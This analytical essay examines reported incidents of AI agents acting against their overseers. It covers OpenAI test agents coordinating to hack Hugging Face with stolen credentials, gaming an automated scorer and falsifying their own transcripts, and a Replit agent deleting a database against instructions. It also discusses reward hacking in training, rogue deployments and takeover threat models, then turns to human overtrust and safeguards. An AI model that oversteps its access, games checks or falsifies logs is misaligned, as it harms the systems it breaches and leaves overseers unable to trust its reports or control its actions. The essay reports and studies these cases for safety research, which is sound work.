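When the AI reader had to pick a main motive, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. OpenAI's report emphasizes solutions more, describing agents that tried to cheat by finding answers online. Both accounts describe cheating, but an agent that studies the scorer is preparing to deceive whatever checks its work, while an agent that wants an answer only has to find a file.

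### Applying the signs to both cases

The Replit agent needed no special skill to delete a database it already had access to, whereas the OpenAI agents found previously unknown security holes and combined them with stolen credentials to get into systems outside their test. They also made many mistakes. Some crashed their own runs with risky experiments, one accidentally impersonated another, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a proposal before going ahead. Even their central belief about the scorer was false. If they had known that OpenAI wasn't checking their transcripts, they would probably have submitted the flags they had calculated and had no reason to attack anyone. Skeptics are therefore right that error helped cause the attack, but that error only gave the agents a problem to solve, and they worked on it with considerable skill.

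Their responses to obstacles also look goal-directed. Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots, and they looked for workarounds. The coordinating agent's behavior is better evidence, because it changed course when the attack stopped being useful. It had aimed to replace the programs used in the test, which would have been possible if Hugging Face's systems also supplied them. When other agents found no such connection, it seems to have stopped pursuing the attack. An agent stuck in a loop, or one acting out a story about hackers, would have had no particular reason to stop there. The Replit agent met no obstacle that we know of, so its case doesn't show whether it would have found a way around one.

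Seven hundred agents did the same thing, but they were reading one another's messages, so their number is weaker evidence against chance than if they had acted independently. Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90% after one of them confirmed a way into Hugging Face's files. A single post may have recruited hundreds, so the total is a poor guide to how often an agent would attack by itself. Some may have treated the posts as instructions, like the agents in Mavali and colleagues' study that obeyed a stray note. Agents also improvised message boards repeatedly, which is more informative. They did so during training in May, and the founder of the main board didn't know about a smaller one that had existed about five hours earlier. But OpenAI had trained the internal model while the first boards were in use, so this may be a learned habit.

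Nobody varied the agents' incentives on purpose, but the broken tasks in ExploitGym had a similar effect. Of its 898 tasks, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, yet OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. *Instrumental Choices* found, on a smaller scale, that agents broke rules more often when the proper route was blocked. The ExploitGym comparison is confounded, because agents that worked longer were also more likely to find the board, and hard tasks may have kept them working longer. But many agents held back a flag they had good reason to think was correct because they expected the scorer to reject it, which suggests they were working towards a passing score and not just the flag.

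The cases where agents broke instructions offer evidence for both unreliability and misaligned goals. Lemkin's agent may have lost his instruction from its working text, or given it too little weight. OpenAI's agents were told to use only the intended weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. They discussed this limit at length and put enormous effort into getting around it, so they had not forgotten it.

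But OpenAI also reports that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can drop more than a hundredfold when they run with the system prompt and scaffold from its commercial products. That prompt encourages models to stay within bounds. Skeptics can fairly say that an agent determined to gain forbidden access should not be so sensitive to its setup. The result is preliminary, though, and OpenAI changed the prompt and the scaffold together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Even a hundredfold reduction doesn't guarantee safety among tens of thousands of agents, since a single agent started the message board that the others joined.

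The Replit agent admitted breaking its instruction only when Lemkin asked afterwards, whereas OpenAI's agents wrote that their actions were out of scope while carrying them out. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Marcus's doubt about whether models understand such sentences still applies, but similar sentences seem to have affected what agents did in a few cases. One agent had access to a stranger's email account and asked the board whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a person, and the first agent dropped it. One agent described the attack as malicious and declined to join. Another took part but refrained from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

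The agents could therefore recognize a limit and act on it, but they rarely did. None alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six transcripts in which an agent considered doing so. One agent noted that it had no user to notify, and another that reporting the exposed credentials was not its task.

The Replit agent's claim that the data was gone could be ordinary confabulation, but the OpenAI agents did extra work whose only use was to mislead. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain falsified entries, in which the recorded command or its output was not the real one. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests of this technique, and no agent managed to change what its transcript already contained. They can't rule out subtler falsification.

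But the agents were mainly trying to deceive the automated scorer. They rarely reasoned about hiding from people, apart from a few cases such as giving malicious files harmless descriptions. They also didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, which openly described the cheating. An agent trying to keep its aims secret from OpenAI would have had good reason to disguise its reasoning first.

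### Bad security, bad rewards or a normal accident

Skeptics' main explanations of the incident do not depend on the agents being incompetent. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She thinks talk of autonomy or intent suits OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look powerful.

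The record supports much of her complaint. Many of OpenAI's research agents shared the same credentials for the software store. The company let the June test continue after an alert and resumed testing three days after agents caused an outage. OpenAI admits that its incident-response leaders did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company conceding that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

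Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. Khlaaf can reasonably deny that the models have intent in the human sense, but this matters little here because the agents plainly had an aim that organized their behavior. She blames the developer's negligence rather than the model's incompetence, and that negligence is more dangerous if the developer's models are competent.

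Another explanation is that the software pursued the objective it was given. Before OpenAI published its report, Willison (2026) suspected that the key was a kind of reinforcement learning that rewards results a program can verify. OpenAI's account of the training supports him. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original into its answer, and the training process rewarded it. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time, and was again rewarded.

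OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the internal model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed fairly level, but its more serious forms rose sharply. This is a persuasive account of where the behavior came from, and it doesn't assume that the machine has a mysterious will of its own.

However, it concedes that the behavior was directed. It also uses "objective" for both the agents' instructions and what their training rewarded. The instructions told the agents to use one particular weakness, but training had often rewarded success by any route that worked. When the two conflicted, most of the agents on the board did what training had rewarded. Critics of the skeptics call this misalignment, as does OpenAI's report.

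Shah and colleagues' definition of a misgeneralized goal applies only to systems capable of the intended task, and no agent could complete an impossible task as intended. But the agents could have reported that the task was impossible, as many of them had already concluded in their reasoning. If reporting that counts as the intended task, they were able to do what OpenAI would have wanted and did something else.

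The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) blames the complexity of modern systems. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that some systems are so complex that even flawless management can't prevent every accident. That argument is hard to reconcile with Khlaaf's view that competent engineering would have prevented this accident. OpenAI's own chronology supports Khlaaf's view, since it shows that staff had several opportunities to intervene before the attack.

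The commentary compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a program that a graduate student wrote to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread out of control, and it reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. The comparison fits the lack of malice and the surprise, but it fits the cause less well, because the student wrote the methods by which the worm spread, whereas no one at OpenAI wrote a plan for attacking Hugging Face. The commentary appeared nine days before the two detailed reports, so it could not use their evidence. The worm led to the first computer emergency response team, and building a trusted international network of such teams took more than a decade. The commentary argues that AI needs something similar sooner, and this advice doesn't depend on what caused the incident.

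### How far did the agents' aims reach?

Cotra, one of the three investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion, which she presents as her personal view. In July, more than a thousand agents worked on projects that outlasted individual agents. Six months earlier, a typical reward hack involved one agent that edited a test or opened a file of answers. She feels that this jump covered more than half the way from those earlier hacks to an AI takeover. She also expects that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

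Skeptics can answer that the agents were trying to pass a test. The agents' searches for credentials and wider access mostly served that aim, and no one has shown that they sought power for some purpose of their own. An agent that gives up on a target once it proves useless for a test behaves very differently from one that collects power for later. Cotra's estimate also depends on knowing what a takeover would require. We don't know that, so we can't say what fraction of the way to a takeover one incident went.

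Her point about concealment is stronger. The agents put little effort into hiding from people because they were trying to get past an automated scorer. If they had expected a human to read their transcripts and fail them, the same aim would have given them a reason to deceive that person. So a goal that ends with the task can still lead an agent to work against its overseers during the task.

Some of the agents also sacrificed their own chances of success to help others. They volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their runs but might reveal how the scorer worked. One agent with a very large remaining budget was reluctant to sacrifice it, but agreed after others pressed it. A system that cared only about its own score would not obviously do this. Many of the volunteers already expected to fail, though, so they may have thought they had little to lose. OpenAI suggests that the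 agents learned to collaborate from training with an official teamwork tool, where cooperation is rewarded. Neither explanation involves a lasting ambition, but the agents' aims were evidently wider than the tasks OpenAI had set them individually.

Shared storage also complicates the distinction between short and lasting goals. The agent that founded the message board passed its notes to another with the same task and a larger budget, which took over its research. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store and used them to regain administrator access at OpenAI. None of these agents needed a goal that lasted beyond its own run, because the store kept the earlier agents' work available to any later agent with a similar problem. Skeptics may be right that each agent's aim was short-lived, but a company would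 still have to deal with a project that continues after the agents working on it have stopped.

### Other evidence from real use and testing

In the weeks after the attack, Axios reports, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. METR has collected a broader set of cases in which agents acted clearly against their user's intention. It began the collection for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

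METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases and grades them for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception. Twenty-five involve both. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

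These figures don't measure how often agents misbehave. Eighteen cases come from METR's own capability tests, and METR chose them as the most interesting of a much larger number, including more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, mostly Anthropic's system cards, and companies reported the remaining two anonymously. A company that publishes more will appear to have more trouble. But METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehavior and believes that most of the publicly reported cases occurred in real use, so the usual complaint about contrived scenarios is weaker here than against the blackmail experiments.

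METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the findings of the Frontier Risk Report. When tasks were hard, agents "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. It judged that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or protected it from a determined effort to shut it down.

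The finding about power gives some support to skeptics who say that agents' aims end with their tasks. The finding about hard tasks fits less well with the view that confusion explains nearly all failures, because METR's cases all involved agents knowingly acting beyond their task. Both findings date from before July. Since then, the Hugging Face agents have falsified entries in their own transcripts. The agents were only testing the method, but the falsified entries make it less certain that investigators can rely on an intact record.

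The UK government's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs, an average of nearly two per affected run. This could mean that one unsanctioned action leads to another, or that a few runs offered more opportunities.

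## Is overtrust the main danger?

METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every incident on its list, but monitoring helps only if people act on what it finds. OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym test continue after an alert. Skeptics who see overtrust as the main danger expect such lapses to become more common as AI improves, because people check a system less when it rarely fails.

### How a better system can let more errors through

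*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes automation bias as accepting what an automated system recommends and disregarding information that contradicts it. Researchers first identified it in aviation. It need not involve laziness. Someone who checks 50 outputs finds about five errors if one in ten is wrong, but only about one if one in 50 is wrong, and then has good reason to spend the time on something else.

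Cook argues in *The valley of medium reliability* that safety can get worse before it gets better as a technology becomes more reliable. Early GPS navigation made useful suggestions, but nobody trusted it blindly. As it improved, people began to trust it when they shouldn't, which made it more dangerous. It is now good enough that the danger has fallen again.

The table works this out for 1,000 outputs, using illustrative figures.

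| Error rate | Errors | Share caught | Errors that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 2% | 20 | 90% | 2 |
| 2% | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 2% | 20 | 40% | 12 |

Suppose a system makes 100 errors and people catch 90 of them, so 10 get through. A better system makes only 20 errors, but if people trust it more and catch only 40% of them, 12 get through. The improvement backfires only if people catch fewer than half of the errors, which means checking has to get much worse. Even then, people may think the time they saved is worth two extra errors.

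To show that people check less carefully as errors become rarer, researchers would have to plant known errors in the AI output people review, vary how often the rest of the output is wrong, and measure the share of planted errors that people catch. The planted errors would need to be equally hard to spot at every error rate. Otherwise people might catch fewer because a better system's mistakes are subtler. If the catch rate stayed near 90% as the other errors became rarer, the skeptics' worry would be misplaced. Shorter reading times or quicker approvals would be weaker evidence, since a careful person may sensibly skim output that is usually right.

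### Doctors who receive wrong advice

The medical experiments test the narrower question of how people respond to wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of both groups consulted the chatbot, and physicians who received flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Their AI training evidently didn't fully protect them. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice, so part of the difference may be due to good advice raising scores.

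*Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms while seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
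| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show that expertise reduces automation bias without removing it. They also complicate the skeptics' argument, because the radiologists kept deferring to a system that, after a perfect start, was wrong 30% of the time. People's trust may depend more on a system's reputation and early record than on its current error rate. If so, overtrust is a problem with unreliable systems as well as reliable ones.

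*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without AI. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong answers.

Results from a real clinic are more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who didn't. A program trained to tell the two sets of notes apart did little better than chance, and there was no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot wholesale, but it doesn't show what they would have done if the chatbot's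 report had been seriously wrong.

Better design can also reduce overtrust. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI had access to ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases. The researchers had planted errors in the advice for three of them. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings of the advice by three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light probably works less well on natural errors than on planted ones, because the models rating the advice may make the same mistakes as the chatbot.

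### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca* from 2023, in which two New York lawyers cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the court challenged them, they produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

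The database held 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison, 2025) and 1,455 a year later. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 in November 2026. But new cases have started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. He told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered."

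The decline is evidence against the arithmetic in the first table, at least for invented citations. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which the share of summer associates at law firms who use AI at work rose from 80% to 96% in a year. If lawyers use AI more while courts find fewer fakes, better models are probably letting fewer fakes through. This evidence is indirect, though. The survey covers law firms, while most cases in the database involve people representing themselves, although more than 800 involve lawyers. Courts also rule some time after a filing, and fakes that went unnoticed can't be counted.

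Invented citations are also the easiest legal errors to catch, since a free lookup tool shows whether a case exists. A lawyer has to read carefully to see that a real case doesn't support the argument, and has to know the client to spot a needless concession. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes made such concessions or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. If lawyers check less carefully because the citations are real, these errors could increase while Charlotin's count falls.

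Judges don't always catch AI errors. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal judge's order that cited a nonexistent decision, misquoted legislation and attributed declarations to fictitious people. A law clerk had used AI to draft it. In October 2026 an appeals court gave the case to another judge.

Science has a similar problem on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were invented. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, in which the newest models almost never invented references. The same analysis found them more likely than older models to approve of users' preferences. Unwarranted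 approval is harder to check than a reference, which a reader can look up.

### Misjudging one's own speed

People can also overestimate how much AI helps them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers list 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it.

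AI coding tools have improved since the trial, which is often cited as a verdict on them. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. AI cut those ten developers' time by an estimated 18% and the newcomers' by 4%, but both estimates are consistent with a slowdown of up to 9%. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants also held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR thinks the missing developers and tasks make the benefit look smaller than it is, and that AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026.

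The slowdown is therefore out of date, but users may still misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much value AI added, perhaps because they had the earlier result in mind. Nobody measured the respondents' speed, so we can't tell how accurate their reports were. The original trial is also weak evidence that errors get through because, as Becker and colleagues note, changes accepted into these projects rarely contain mistakes. The trial mainly shows that a user's impression of a tool can't replace measurement.

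### Does human review keep pace?

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it joins the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a company that set out to double its output with AI. The company reached its target after ten months. By then, each reviewer handled about twice as many requests as before, more requests received automated review than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

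The study gives good evidence that human attention per change fell, which looks like the decline in checking that skeptics predict. It gives no evidence that quality per change also fell, since the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did fixes after acceptance. Automated reviewers may have made up for the lost human attention, or some flaws may not have surfaced yet. Even at a flat rate, the number of reversals about doubles when output doubles.

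Studies of public code give mixed evidence on whether people overtrust AI. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote for popular projects, although maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. So people who review AI's code don't necessarily approve it without scrutiny.

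The decline is clearest among people who run many agents at once. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code for AI research and found that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. For people running many agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. For AI-assisted work in general, the gap was small and disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

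Some companies have dropped human review deliberately. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM's instruction that people must not review its code. Automation bias doesn't explain a policy like this, and training staff to be more vigilant won't change it. Whether it counts as overtrust depends on how good the automated checks are.

### What skeptics would do about it

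Skeptics want human oversight to suit the task. A reviewer with two minutes and no access to the evidence can approve an output but can't really check it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that supervising AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. They think market forces will be the main cause, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable, and that regulation should reinforce the trend. StrongDM's rule suggests that market forces sometimes lead to less human supervision instead.

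Another proposal is to demand more reliability as an agent gains autonomy. An agent can be wrong fairly often if it drafts refunds for a clerk to approve, but not if it sends the money itself. The idea comes from industries where the permitted failure rate depends on the damage a failure could do. Rabanser and colleagues cite one standard, SIL 4, that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. They also keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% could still have a high average. Verifying a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent runs without a failure, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000.

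Incident reporting would supply evidence from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database relies on news stories, so its coverage depends on what journalists consider newsworthy. They recommend mandatory reports of adverse events, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers.

Liability would give companies a reason to check. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Willison quotes, argues that a company should answer for its AI's false summaries as it would if a human had written them, because otherwise companies would have an incentive to replace people with AI to escape blame. Narayanan and Kapoor support liability but warn that courts may struggle to determine what caused a harm and that the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful development. They contrast self-driving cars, where investigators can trace a crash to a product, with social media,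 where researchers still dispute which harms the algorithms cause.

They mainly recommend resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning. They favor stronger cybersecurity, more technical expertise in government, transparency rules for developers and support for institutions such as the free press. They argue these measures help however AI develops. They would also promote competition and open models so that one company's failure doesn't affect everyone, but they concede that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

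### Does overtrust compete with misalignment?

Overtrust has probably caused more documented harm so far than misaligned goals have, given thousands of court decisions and an estimated 146,932 invented references in a single year. But the more frequent problem isn't necessarily the more important one. Charlotin, who has the best count of one kind of overtrust, doesn't consider it a major problem.

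Critics reply that overtrust also increases the harm a misaligned system can do. For any harmful output,

expected harm = chance it occurs × chance nobody stops it × damage

Overtrust makes a bad output more likely to get past review, whether it came from a mistake or a misaligned goal. The effect may be larger for misaligned goals. If reviewers catch 40% of accidental errors, they will catch a smaller share of the flaws that a capable system has deliberately placed where they don't look. *Comprehension Audits* treats review of AI research code as a measure of human attention for a similar reason, since fading attention there could let serious problems into future AI systems.

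This reply strengthens the case for working on overtrust but weakens the claim that overtrust, rather than misalignment, is the main danger. The two risks multiply, so reducing either one helps. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, required both weak containment and agents that looked for a way out. A skeptic can still argue that people know more about improving checks than about correcting an AI's aims. That is a good reason to start with checks, if they work against both kinds of failure.

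### Which remedies work for both

| Measure | Against scattered errors | Against a shared wrong aim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limited permissions | Limits the damage | Limits the damage if the agent can't gain more access |
| Logging | Helps people find the cause | Helps if the agent can't alter the log |
| Independent checks | Catch errors the checker doesn't share | Work if the checker doesn't share the aim |
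| Repeating the task and taking the majority answer | Removes most errors | Leaves the problem in place |
| The system's own confidence | Useful if calibrated | Useful only if honest |

Both diagnoses support the first three measures, but misaligned goals make them harder to carry out. Separating live databases from test ones, as Replit did, may be enough to protect a company from an agent that makes mistakes, but an agent that searches for credentials, as OpenAI's did, requires limits that it can't get around with a stolen password.

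Independent checks matter even for ordinary errors. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a lawyer who put a brief through three rounds of AI review without checking the citations himself. Of the 60 cases he cited, 14 did not exist. If each round had independently removed half the fakes, the brief would have started with 112 of them, nearly twice the total number of cases it cited. The rounds must have missed many of the same fakes or added new ones. The judge entered a default judgment against the client and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $40,000 in costs. UA.News also reports that newer models favor their own writing over writing by people and other models more strongly than earlier models did, which is a reason not to let a model review its own work.

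The remedies differ most clearly on repetition, which averages out variation but not bias. If all copies of an agent share a wrong aim, they will reach the same wrong result, and their agreement may convince people that it is right. Copies that share a mistaken belief will agree too, so if repetition doesn't improve the results, that doesn't prove the agent has a wrong aim.

The usefulness of confidence reports also depends on which diagnosis is right. Rabanser and colleagues want users to use an agent's stated confidence to decide whether to act on an output, verify it or hand it over. A company might send every output below 90% to a person. If the agent is only overconfident, the company can compare its reports with its results and adjust the cutoff. But an agent with misaligned goals could report 99% on an output to keep people from reading it, and good calibration on ordinary tasks wouldn't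 expose this. The physicians' traffic light avoided this weakness because other models supplied the ratings.

### The cost of being wrong

If companies treat every failure as unreliability, they will extend permissions as error rates fall, even to any systems with wrong aims. Repetition and better training would remove the clumsy mistakes that might have prompted someone to look more closely. The resulting harm could be rare but severe, and hard to undo.

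Governments could also do harm by making the opposite mistake, preparing for misaligned superintelligence when AI turns out to be an ordinary unreliable tool. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this may concentrate powerful models in a few companies. A flaw in one model could then affect every product built on it, and fewer outside researchers could study the models. Meanwhile, patients and litigants would keep suffering from errors that cheaper safeguards could have caught.

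Narayanan and Kapoor reject choosing measures by multiplying each outcome's probability by its harm, because AI has no record of similar catastrophes from which to estimate the probabilities, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They recommend measures that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Limited permissions, protected logs and independent checks meet that standard. Open models don't clearly meet it, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, and neither does reducing human review solely because an agent has made few errors. A low error rate may justify lighter checks on work that people can reverse, but it is a weaker reason to let an agent take irreversible actions alone, because an agent with a misaligned goal could have the same record.
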